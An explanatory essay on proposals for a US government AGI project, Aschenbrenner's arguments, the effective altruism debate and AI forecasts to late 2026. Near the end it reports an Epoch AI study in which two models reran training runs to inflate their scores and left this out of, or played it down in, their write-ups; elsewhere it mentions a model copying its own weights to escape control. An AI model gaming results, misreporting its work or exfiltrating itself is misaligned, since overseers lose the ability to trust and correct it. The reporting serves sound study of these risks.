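# Is "arms race" the right framing for a national AI programme? The Manhattan Project proposal and the debate in effective altruism

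## The proposal for a government AGI programme and the terms of the dispute

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, recommended that the United States build artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a government programme like the Manhattan Project. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government AGI project in an essay five months before the recommendation. Critics replied to the USCC that a programme meant to win a race to AGI would start that race or speed it up.

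### What the commission asked for

Congress created the commission in 2000 as an advisory body to study how trade with China affects national security. Under the USCC's *Charter*, it has 12 members, three chosen by each party's leaders in each chamber, and must report to Congress every year.

The first of the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members approved the report. The recommendation specifies two instruments but no sum of money. The first is authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with the funding for them. A company that must build a data centre before it can deliver anything has good reason to want a customer committed for longer than one annual budget.

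The other instrument is a "DX rating". Under *11.603 Procedures* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, orders with this rating take priority over both ordinary orders and those with the lower "DO" rating. Most Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating, according to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), whereas only the defense secretary can approve a DX. The agency's 2023 list of DX programmes includes the Trident and Minuteman III nuclear missiles and the president's helicopters. If Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had promised a batch to a cloud company and the government then placed a DX order for the same chips, the government would get them first. The rating does not let officials seize anything, as the newsletter essay *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* points out, but first claim on every chip, transformer and data centre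 would come close to command over that part of the economy.

The USCC offered very little argument for a proposal of this size. According to *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to occur nowhere else in the report of almost 800 pages, even though one chapter deals with technological competition. In that chapter, the commission found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and its allies had the advantage in advanced chips, but that China was advancing fast. At the launch, the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024) mentioned AI once, in a list with semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology, and did not mention AGI.

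Why would a country that is already ahead need a crash programme? Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to his colleagues, gave his answer elsewhere. If China reached AGI first, he said in remarks that The Washington Times (2024) reported, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". In February 2025 he told Axios that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He described the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as contracts with industry too. (That is half the story for the bomb: private firms built and ran the plants, but an army general commanded the whole.)

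The interviewer also asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had just surprised many Americans. Kuiken said he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for warnings from the intelligence agencies. As an argument from caution, this has some force, but it would apply equally well if China were one year behind or ten, so Congress cannot use it to judge how much urgency the facts justify.

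When asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken granted that there were risks to confront and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer addressed who should hold AGI, but not whether anyone could hold it safely. Much of the later dispute concerns the difference between those two questions.

### AGI, ASI, timelines and loss of control

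AGI is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A single AGI system could, for example, take over from an experienced accountant, programmer or paralegal and do each job as well. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. It could, for example, finish in a week drug research that would take the best laboratories a decade.

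The commission's definition shifts from AGI to ASI. Systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" are AGI, but in the same sentence these systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much closer to ASI. (Press reports quoted a version with "usurp" in place of "surpass".) The difference matters for strategy because a state that reached AGI a few months early would gain a very large and able workforce, while ASI might give it a lead no rival could match. A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not settle how soon ASI would follow.

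A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to AGI arriving by various dates. Someone who in late 2026 puts the chance at 20% by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2045 has fairly short timelines, where "short" means within about five years. Timelines do not by themselves commit anyone to a policy.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer constrain or correct an advanced AI system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, off the company's computers before its training is complete. Switching off the original would then not stop the copy. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous whether it came from an American project or a foreign one.

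### Why effective altruists care

Many of the people arguing about the proposal belong to effective altruism (EA) or work close to it. EA is a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and then do it. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, and its early members were best known for comparing charities, such as those that buy mosquito nets to prevent malaria, by how much good each donation did. The same kind of comparison drew many of them to very large dangers that few people work on. If loss of control over AGI could kill everyone, even a small cut in its probability matters a great deal, and a race could raise that probability by leaving developers less time for safety work. Members also worry that whoever runs a single dominant project might gain power that nobody could take back. Some therefore want to keep AGI out of the hands of any one government, while others want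 to make sure that an authoritarian state does not get it first. A fair number of members work in AI companies, research groups and government, where they might help build such a project or decline to.

### What a "Manhattan Project for AI" could be

The label "Manhattan Project" covers several different arrangements. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) treats massive funding and strategic urgency as the essential likeness to the original, with resources roughly ten to a hundred times those of existing projects, which would put the effort beyond private means. Size alone no longer distinguishes a national project. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that private funding of the frontier AI industry exceeds $1 trillion, and ten times that would be more than the US government spends in a year. Who pays, who is in command and who has access are better guides,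 and the main versions differ on these broadly as follows.

| Form | Who pays | Who commands | Who may see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding and contracts | The state for what it orders, investors for the rest | Company managers, within the contract and defence rules | The company, the state as customer, and the public where the company may sell |
| Joint venture under state direction | Companies and the state, perhaps with allied states | A joint board on which officials have the last word | The partners, and others on terms the board sets |
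| Nationalisation | Taxpayers, who must also compensate the old owners | A government department or agency | Whomever the government chooses |
| Secret laboratory | Taxpayers, through a budget few legislators can read | An official or officer who answers to the president | Cleared staff and a handful of political leaders |

On Kuiken's account, the commission's proposal belongs in the top row. Contracts can give a government more control than the word suggests. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes how this works for arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. The US government typically owns no stake in them, but it is their main customer, issues the security clearances, restricts what foreigners may learn, stations its own staff in their plants, and can compel them to put its orders first.

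In a joint venture, the government both funds the work and helps to run it. *Soft Nationalization* cites as one precedent the War Industries Board, which steered American industry during the First World War. The partners could also include other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would carry out the largest training runs. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, in the Washington Examiner, calls a second Manhattan Project unfeasible and proposes a looser joint venture, modelled on the public-private programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

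Nationalisation means the state takes over ownership and control. *Soft Nationalization* treats it as a last resort, because Microsoft, Google and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion and their AI laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of their businesses. Yet a government might gain most of the same control without buying any shares. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. Whether it could do so without the approval of Congress or the courts is in dispute. Ownership may therefore be a poor measure of government control, which is presumably why The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the word "nationalization" can "obscure as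 much as it clarifies".

The secret laboratory is closest to the historical model. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. An AI version would not need a remote desert site because computing can be spread over many places. According to *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a government could instead secretly support private companies. A project run through a contract with secret terms would fit both the top and bottom rows of the table.

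The commission did not choose among these forms. According to the Reuters report *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024), it stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* finds other details missing, including who would lead the project, whether the top companies would have to merge, whether their many foreign employees could take part, and whether the military would ever release AGI to the public. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that, besides building AGI, a successful national project would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries. A purchasing contract would not do this. A supporter who is thinking of contracts and a critic who is thinking of a secret military monopoly can therefore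 be arguing about different projects.

### Three questions in one sentence

The recommendation also packs three answers into a single sentence. They are separate, and a person can accept one and reject the next:

1. Is there a race between the United States and China to build AGI?
2. If so, should a state try to win it?
3. If it should, is a national project the way to do so?

Kuiken answers yes throughout. Researchers at Forethought, an institute with close ties to effective altruism, disagree with him about the project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they take racing with China seriously and acknowledge that a longer American lead could buy time to slow down later. But their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that merging the Western developers into one project would do more harm than good. They think China would probably speed up in response, so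 the United States would gain little, and the merged project would hold too much power. Such a merger is called centralisation, and it can happen with or without state ownership.

Others may accept that there is a race but doubt that anyone should take part. If the first state to build ASI would lose control of it, winning is worth nothing, and a treaty looks better than racing. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* raises a more practical doubt, that America might lose. The essay quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months when the United States had none ready, which suggests that a contest between state-directed programmes might favour China. Bostrom would rather reduce the rivalry by letting foreigners, including rival governments, buy shares in American AGI companies so that they profit if those companies succeed.

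People could also support a national project without believing there is a race. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. People might favour a government programme solely to prevent theft, or to have a single developer that could stop and check its work without a competitor close behind, even if China had no plans to build AGI.

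## The case for a national AI project

Aschenbrenner (2024) made the most developed argument for a national AI project in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published online that June. OpenAI had fired him in April. He says this was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). According to Fortune (2025), people in AI safety already knew his writing, but to most others he seemed to appear overnight. Axios mentioned his roots in effective altruism (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Alongside the essay, he launched a fund to invest in AGI, which gave him a financial interest in readers believing him, though that does not make any of his premises false.

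As numbered steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AGI is near, and could plausibly arrive by 2027.
2. Superintelligence will follow within about a year, or a few years at most.
3. The first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
4. Companies cannot keep the technology from foreign spies on their own.
5. The heads of companies should not command something so powerful.
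6. Only a state can get competing developers to slow down together and fix safety problems, and only a state can stop others from building superintelligence.
7. So the US government will take charge of building AGI, and it should.

For the last step, in the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive": the government will step in whether anyone likes it or not. He also makes the normative claim that a government project is the best of several bad options. The two claims need different support. The forecast only requires officials to believe, rightly or wrongly, that superintelligence decides wars and that companies leak. A reader could also accept the forecast and dread the result. Aschenbrenner connects the two claims by arguing that if the project is coming anyway, it should start early enough to leave time to prepare.

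The argument depends on six premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of theft is in some sense enough by itself to require a government project. But theft would only justify such a project if the AI systems were going to matter a great deal, so this shorter argument still needs the first three premises or something close to them.

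### From GPT-4 to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean, in particular, a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. His forecast in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* extends trends measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms were saving computing power at about the same rate. He expected two to three orders of magnitude from bigger computers and one to three from better algorithms in the four years after GPT-4. His best guess for the total was five, a 100,000-fold increase. He expected further gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which means letting a model use tools, reason in steps and work on a task for weeks.

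An increase of similar size had separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner likens to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He argues that another such increase should produce a model comparable to an expert. The comparison with people is the weak point, because orders of magnitude measure what goes into a model and don't show how much input it takes to replace a researcher. He admits that such comparisons are "difficult and flawed", and that progress might stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on. But he could point to earlier forecasts that had been too low. On a test of high-school competition mathematics, the best models went from about 5% to 50% in a year, when experts had expected little progress, and had passed 90% by the time he wrote.

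Other critics objected more to the predicted date of AGI than to the proposed method. An August 2024 article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that a three-year deadline would let governments justify almost anything, whereas a decade would leave time for safety research and diplomacy.

*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes the next step, an "intelligence explosion". Aschenbrenner estimates that once AI can do AI research, a company could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, whereas a leading laboratory had a few hundred. He thinks they could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year.

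Perhaps the most compelling objection Aschenbrenner has heard, he says, came from his friend James Bradbury. Universities already employ tens of thousands of machine learning researchers, yet they contribute little to frontier models, apparently because they lack the computing power for experiments. A hundred million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and do not know the laboratories' methods. He adds that the automated researchers would only have to use the chips ten times as well, by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments, rather than speed up research a million-fold.

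Another objection is that ideas get harder to find, and Aschenbrenner responds with a rough calculation. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years, while a leading laboratory's research staff grew perhaps tenfold over such a period. If ten times the effort makes algorithms 100 times more efficient, and that lets the company run 100 times as many automated researchers, each round of progress supplies more than enough researchers for the next. But the calculation attributes all the progress to extra staff. Computing power was also growing about a hundredfold every four years, so some of the progress may have come from bigger experiments. Aschenbrenner also allows for a slower course, in which AI speeds up research by half or more in 2026 or 2027, threefold a year later and tenfold by 2028 or 2029. That would still be very fast, but it would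 give a government a little more time to react.

### Military advantage

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that superintelligence would decide wars. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and had at least as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years, including guided bombs and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. If billions of automated scientists could complete a century of military research in under a decade, a lead of one to three years might matter as much.

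But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can deter an attacker if even a few of its warheads would survive. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at nearly the same moment, without a rehearsal, and be sure enough of success to risk its own cities. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could locate the submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage the launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Nobody has built any of this, and most of it would need factories, which take longer to set up than software. His fallback is hacking, and a lead of months might be enough if superintelligent hackers could shut down an ordinary military.

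A rival that believed this premise would have good reason to strike before it was too late. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, and expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the start. The premise is therefore dangerous even if it is false, because a frightened government that believes it could attack.

### Spies

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner named two targets for theft, the weights of a finished model and what he called algorithmic secrets. These secrets are the methods that make training work, and an employee could explain many of them in a short conversation. He thought they could be worth as much to China as a training cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with hardly any background checks. He quoted an indictment alleging that a Google employee took AI code out of the company by pasting it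 into Apple's Notes app and saving the notes as PDFs.

Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that would be just as easy to pass on, and he thinks AI companies could copy their precautions. But he doubts that any company could keep its secrets once AGI became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. One security expert, whom he does not name, told him that China would probably still get the weights even if a private company did everything it could to protect them, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance below 10%. A government can vet staff far more intrusively, jail people who leak and guard a data centre like a military base.

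But spies steal secrets from governments too. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) agrees with him about the threat, and judges that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. It also warns that a national project would not be easy to secure.

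Companies may also need the state's help without having to be under its control. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same diagnosis. It puts most laboratories at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale and estimates that reaching level 5, which would stop the most capable states, could take five years of research. It proposes a public-private partnership. In the talk *Security*, a leader of a cross-industry task force of about 40 people described an effort to give American laboratories the option of level 5 within three years.

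Aschenbrenner could reply that three to five years is too long if AGI arrives in 2027, and that companies will not move fast enough voluntarily. A laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown for security falls behind one that does not. This is a good argument for compelling companies to act, but Congress could do that by law and leave them separate and privately owned. The threat of theft therefore supports mandatory security much better than it supports a merger.

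### Who should be in command

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government, and would not need employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. The special structures that AI companies set up to restrain their leaders failed the first time they were tested, he writes (presumably he means OpenAI's board, which removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days). By contrast, courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries.

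The obvious worry is that a single project would give one president the same power. Aschenbrenner's chapter on China strengthens this worry, because he warns there that robot soldiers would obey a dictator perfectly, and such an army would have no generals who might refuse an order. As safeguards, he proposes a role for Congress, Senate confirmation for the project's leaders, and partnership with democratic allies.

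### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner thinks that people can solve the problem of controlling systems smarter than themselves, but that failure could easily be catastrophic if they have to solve it during an intelligence explosion. He therefore proposes getting far enough ahead to "spend some of our lead".

Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China when tests suggest that its newest model may be deceiving its developers. It could stop for six months to investigate and still be 18 months ahead. With a lead of two months, the same pause would leave it four months behind. On this view, racing now makes it possible to slow down later, when slowing down matters most. Competing companies could not pause in this way, because each would fear that the others would carry on, and a theft would wipe out the lead. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year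 in which the situation changes every week.

A lead helps only if the project is willing to use it to slow down. Its leaders would have heard for years that a few months could decide the future of the world, and someone would then have to tell them to stop for six months. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes setting thresholds in advance at which development must halt, and giving both technical staff and leaders ways to call an emergency pause. Aschenbrenner proposes nothing as specific in his essay. He imagines officials weighing a three-month delay against a report that China has stolen the weights, and says he is not confident that a government would handle this well, only that startups would be closer to "praying for the best".

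Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope that the United States and China will sign a safety treaty and slow down together. He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building some more. An AI treaty would be far less stable if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, because a country could gain that lead by cheating. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he is too pessimistic about cooperation and never properly considers a pause. His own forecasts lend the critique some support, since he expects the largest clusters of 2030 to use more than 20% of US electricity production, which would be hard to hide from inspectors. He could answer that better algorithms would let a country cheat with much less power.

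He would therefore offer a deal only once it was clear that America would win. China and other rivals would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, backed by American military power, in which countries that agreed to forgo the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power.

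### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do with its lead if it built AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI is possible, know more about how to build it, and have strong reasons to hurry. Gwern suggests the United States could sabotage China's AI programmes by hacking, ask the United Nations to ban them and approve air strikes, or buy China off with a share. It could also do nothing and enjoy economic growth of 10% or more until the Chinese systems arrive. Supporters of racing should say which option they would choose, and why they think a government would take it instead of settling for something easier.

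Gwern rejects "ask the AGI" as an answer. If the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work, a cleverer adviser won't change that. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal. This might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but it was never going to happen.

Aschenbrenner's deal only partly answers Gwern's question, though it does so better than most supporters of a project have. Whether it works depends on how fast AI improves during the lead. If AGI leads to superintelligence within a year, the lead grows, and China might have to accept terms. If progress is slower, China catches up, and the leader has lost its advantage and provoked a more determined competitor. Even if progress is fast, someone has to enforce the deal if China, a nuclear power, rejects it or cheats, and Aschenbrenner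 does not say what an American president would do then.

### Whether the state will take charge

Aschenbrenner uses the US response to Covid to show how suddenly governments can move. In late February 2020, almost nobody in power was acting on the virus. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The original Manhattan Project also started slowly. In its early days, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. Aschenbrenner expects frightening demonstrations of AI, such as a system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself, to make the US government act just as suddenly.

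His premises might be true without justifying a national project, because AI may be more like electricity than like a bomb. Every tank and missile takes electricity to manufacture. A country without it could not fight one that had it, yet no government launched a Manhattan Project for electricity or took over the whole industry. The same goes for steel, computing and the internet. Armed forces buy these things on the open market and keep secret only the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. The state controls an unusually large share of the supply chain for nuclear weapons. If AI is a general input that becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with secret data, tools and plans, a government can guard those without taking over the laboratories.

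Aschenbrenner's account of AI partly supports this. He describes the models of 2024 as badly hobbled, and says it takes a lot of tedious work to fit them into a business. But he expects that to end with the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can join an organisation and do a job much as a new employee would. A thief would need to add very little to a stolen copy of such a system, and if it could do AI research, the thief could use it to build superintelligence, which has no parallel in electricity. The disagreement is over how much a user still has to add to a finished model before it is militarily decisive, and the answer could change from one generation of models to the next.

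His forecast is also quite broad. He says the project need not mean nationalisation and could work through defence contracts or a joint venture. If large defence contracts are enough to count, the prediction is fairly safe and not very informative. In the bolder version, the laboratories merge and a few hundred top researchers move to a secure site.

### AGI realism

In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism" and places it between two camps. The "doomers", in his description, want to pause AI indefinitely and ignore the threat from authoritarian states. The "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, want AI to advance as fast as possible and deny the risks, which he thinks means they do not really believe in AGI. AGI realism has three tenets:

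- Superintelligence is a matter of national security, because it will be the most powerful weapon anyone has built.
- America must lead. This rules out a simple pause, and it also requires building the largest data centres in the United States and protecting them from spies.
- "We need to not screw it up." The dangers of war and loss of control are real but manageable, provided that serious people prepare for them.

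None of these tenets mentions a government project. The Forethought researchers who oppose merging the Western developers could accept most of them, as could someone who wanted strict security rules and several competing companies. The second and third tenets can also conflict, and the essay relies on a comfortable lead to reconcile them. With a lead of only a few weeks, an AGI realist would have to choose between staying ahead and stopping to make the system safe.

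### Predictions to check by 2028

Aschenbrenner calls his story the single most likely scenario and gives dates for it, though he expects to have got important parts wrong. The table draws on the chapters already discussed and on *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, which covers investment and electricity.

| When | What he predicted in June 2024 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | American laboratories leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | Difficult, since a successful theft may never come to light |
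| 2025–26 | Models beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | Tests against experts in their own fields |
| 2026 | A big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year; the largest training cluster draws about 1 gigawatt; world AI investment reaches about $500 billion a year | Company accounts and power supply contracts |
| 2026–27 | Washington seriously asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Hearings, budgets and official statements |
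| By the end of 2027 | AI can do the work of an AI researcher; AI investment passes $1 trillion a year | Whether a laboratory can run its research without human researchers; company accounts |
| 2027–28 | Companies train models on clusters costing over $100 billion; agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work widely | Construction costs and employment figures |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The government project is under way, with merged laboratories, trillions from Congress and a coalition of democracies | Laws, mergers and treaties |
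| 2028–29 | The intelligence explosion is under way, with superintelligence by 2030 | Whether the pace of AI research has risen about tenfold |

Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared the essay with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions it examined about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course, but the political ones had done much worse. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had loosened export controls, although Aschenbrenner wanted China kept out. But according to a New York Times report discussed in *Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI*, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led the White House to consider vetting models before release, which resembled the alarm Aschenbrenner had foreseen.

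So far, AI has advanced about as fast as he expected, but the state has not taken it over, as we would expect if AI is like electricity. The test isn't finished, because his window for the project runs to the end of 2028 and he always thought the government would step in late and suddenly.

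## Whether taking AGI seriously means expecting it soon

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology have held up well enough that his outlook can look like a package, in which anyone who takes AGI seriously must expect it soon and support a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Written out as a chain, the reasoning goes:

1. AGI would matter enormously.
2. So people should expect it soon.
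3. So governments should prepare now.
4. So they should build a national project.

The claim that AGI would matter enormously doesn't imply that it will arrive soon. Cheap fusion power would also matter enormously, but that is no reason to expect it by 2030. There is a modest causal link, since investors put large sums into AI because they think it will matter, and the money brings AGI closer. But then the evidence about the date is the spending, which a forecaster can look at directly.

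Many AI researchers have expected AGI to transform the world without expecting it soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, about a quarter of a century later. More than half also saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI overtaking people at most tasks.

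People can also act as if AGI were near without thinking that it probably is. A homeowner who puts the chance of a flood in the next ten years at 10% may well buy insurance, but that doesn't mean she expects a flood. Similarly, someone who says "we should plan for 2028" may expect AGI by then or may only be hedging against the possibility.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Many well-informed people now expect AGI soon. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" to check whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

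In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward.

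Patel thinks AI research suits such models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want new concepts, and AI has so far supplied few. AI companies will take any method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one understands why it works, and they can usually measure whether it does.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts that chance at over 50% in a discussion with Erdil recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil and Hassabis work for the same company, so access to inside information probably doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Some of it may come from definitions, since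 "AGI", "full automation" and "better than any human expert" are different events and could be years apart.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Someone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

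| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
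| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on employment and economic output | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Todd attributes his own misses partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread how test scores move. On a steady curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one sooner than it seems.

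This record should lead most people to expect AGI sooner, but it's hard to say by how much. Nearly all the forecasting errors concern things that are easy to measure, while forecasters were right that the economy would carry on much as before. The lack of any large effect on jobs matters as much to a forecast of AGI as the mathematics scores.

The boldest forecasters were also somewhat too early. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would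 delay the leap unless AI's own research made up the difference.

### Whether AI can do AI research

Most very short timelines depend on AI taking over AI research. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines recursive self-improvement as AI doing all of that research without people. As of November 2026, people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. AISI sees reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

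*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how far models can get alone, run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published it, and neither model had seen it.

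Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at similar running times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods from memory. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training). Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

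Newer models came out before Owen and Bye finished their write-up, and their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method without acknowledgement. None of the newer models matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out. The study covered only one task and compared the models with only one human method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

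People working with AI do seem to be making faster progress. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

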